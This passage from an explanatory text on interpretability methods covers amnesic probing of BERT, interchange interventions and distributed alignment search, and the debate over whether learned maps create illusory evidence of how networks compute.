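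| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
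| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

There is strong evidence that BERT uses part of speech. With the 12 broad tags, removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. In a harder test, where the word was hidden from BERT, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 55%. Accuracy fell far more for determiners and conjunctions than for nouns, and in some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" or "final" instead of "a".

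The evidence for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, is much weaker. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and removing the labels meant removing 738 directions, which destroys nearly everything. When BERT couldn't see the word, removing the labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%.

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest example of a property that is decodable but unused. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better after they were removed. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers made BERT's word predictions less accurate, so it may have finished using them by the last layer.

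Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no relation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to show that no relation exists. The correlation also uses raw scores, which make dependency labels look like the most important property. Measuring each effect against the random control instead gives a correlation of about 0.58. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

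#### Removing too much or too little

A classifier's directions may also hold information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar's team checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 96–97% for most properties, but only to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags and 73.8% for dependency labels. Adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed, so a return to the original 94% would not have been a full recovery.

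Removal can also leave traces of a property, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. If the property is the product of two stored numbers, as in the earlier example, a linear classifier finds nothing to remove, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the property. Similarly, when researchers removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

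### Swapping values instead of deleting them

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activation on one input with the corresponding part of its activation on another. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might follow, then check whether the swap changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. In the base input, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input, only the right pair matches, so the answer is also "no". If the researcher copies the source's result for the left pair into the base run, the algorithm treats both pairs as mismatched and predicts "yes". Copying the source's answer would give "no", so a "yes" from the network is good evidence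 that the researcher has changed the intended variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The variable may not sit in particular neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activation space. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, the researcher rotates the base and source activations, swaps the chosen part and rotates back before the network continues. If the variable occupies a single direction *v* of length 1, this becomes

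h′ = h<sub>base</sub> + (v · h<sub>source</sub> − v · h<sub>base</sub>)v

Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This brings back the problem of the powerful decoder, because the map between activations and variables is itself trained to produce the result that the researcher hopes to see.

### When the map does the work

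A rotation assumes, like a linear probe, that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that assumption. They proved that, with an unrestricted invertible map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
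- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Different inputs have different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input and calculate any variable from it. In the shapes example, it could store "left pair matches" in one coordinate and a complete record of the input in the others. A swap then creates a combination that no real input produces, such as a record of two matching shapes alongside the value "left pair doesn't match". The map must turn this combination back into an activation, and the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which one. Whoever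 builds the map can pick an activation that makes the remaining layers output "yes", in which case the map has computed the answer and the network only outputs it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older philosophical worry that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation. Philosophers had presumed that stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would prevent this. The theorem shows that a causal requirement is not enough if the translation between system and computation is unrestricted.

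#### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first.

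The nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to learn it. Linear maps came close to 100% only on fully trained models. When the task was to compare two pairs, a nonlinear map scored over 80% before the network was trained. But for an algorithm that had to copy the first object exactly, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear map's limited capacity.

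Testing on new names distinguished the trained model from the random one. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the map's training data. When the names were also new, the researchers couldn't find a successful map for the random model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random model had probably learned something specific to the names.

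Sutter's team also tested networks whose algorithm was known. The condition "(p and q) or (q and r)" is equivalent to "q and (p or r)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. The team trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula and another to store those of the second. From the second layer on, the correct formula scored perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With nonlinear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly. The experiment favours linear maps because training had placed each result in its own set of neurons, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks store variables this simply.

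Even the wrong formula's scores look respectable, partly because half of the swaps were supposed to leave the answer unchanged. A swap that did nothing would have scored 0.5, much as changing nothing did in the causal editing tests of SAEs.

### A linear map can mislead too

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for a swap along a single direction to succeed without revealing how the network normally works. Their smallest example turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes the output as

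0 × h<sub>1</sub> + 2 × h<sub>2</sub> + 1 × h<sub>3</sub>

The output always equals *x*, and the signal passes through *h*<sub>3</sub>. The network ignores *h*<sub>1</sub>, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is always zero.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping *h*<sub>3</sub> would have produced the same output, but *h*<sub>3</sub> hasn't changed. The swap used the difference between the inputs in *h*<sub>1</sub>, which doesn't affect the output, to activate *h*<sub>2</sub>, which is normally inactive.

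They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about the mango. One of its MLP layers produces 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Earlier research had found that this layer contributed little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this layer that appeared to record which name came first, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

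| Location | Swap of the whole activation | Swap along the DAS direction | After removing the part with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the "part with no effect" is the part that doesn't affect three attention heads central to the task. The direction found there passed every check, so DAS can succeed. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on dimensions whose values don't reach the rest of the model, and swapping the whole layer had no effect. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

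They had tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The directions still worked, which ruled out memorization but not this illusion, because the unread dimensions distinguished the new sentences just as well.

#### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They were defending their own method, DAS. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation can include some of this variation.

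To show this, they applied the test to *h*<sub>3</sub>, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-number example. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output reduced the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer. But rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov's code does, brings the result back to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make *h*<sub>3</sub> look worse. Every direction passes after rescaling, including the supposedly illusory one, because the output depends on only one direction, so this small example can't settle whether the test is sound.

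Wu's team make a more practical objection to the GPT-2 result. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They regard that as a failure to find anything, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller effect still matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

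The two groups also disagree about what counts as a mechanism. The MLP layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it unlikely, since by their argument such directions should exist in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that exchange the information. The result with random weights supports them, because a direction that works equally well in a layer that has learned nothing is poor evidence about what the trained layer does.

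### What a convincing intervention needs

Researchers have to state their prediction before training any map. In the shapes example, they can write down in advance that the algorithm predicts "yes" from two inputs that both give "no". A vaguer prediction, such as "swapping this direction will affect the answer", is much easier to satisfy. Barez and colleagues report wider calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, and a fixed prediction for each swap would meet that standard.

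The control has to match the intervention. Random directions are a fair control for amnesic probing, as a random vector was when Anthropic's team steered a model with an edited explanation. But when a researcher has searched for the best direction, a random one is too weak a control. A fairer control repeats the whole search on a network with random weights, which has no learned variable to find. Swapping the entire layer is also useful, because it tests whether the layer normally affects the answer.

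Recent work restricts the map in several ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows only invertible linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes DAS as confining each variable to a low-dimensional subspace. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, which prevents them from amplifying a faint signal. Even with linear maps, how many numbers must be fitted depends on the dimension of the subspace. In a 768-dimensional space, choosing one direction means fitting 767 numbers, compared with 147,456 for a 384-dimensional subspace.

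Linear maps, like linear probes, can miss nonlinear variables, and Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how much complexity to allow. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead starts with an alignment between a network and an algorithm and works out which changes to the representation would preserve that alignment.

The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorized. For the sentences about giving, that meant new names as well as new sentences. A researcher should also run the same test on rival algorithms, because more than one algorithm can fit the same network. With linear maps, the wrong formula scored 0.75, which might have looked like partial success if nobody had tested the right one.
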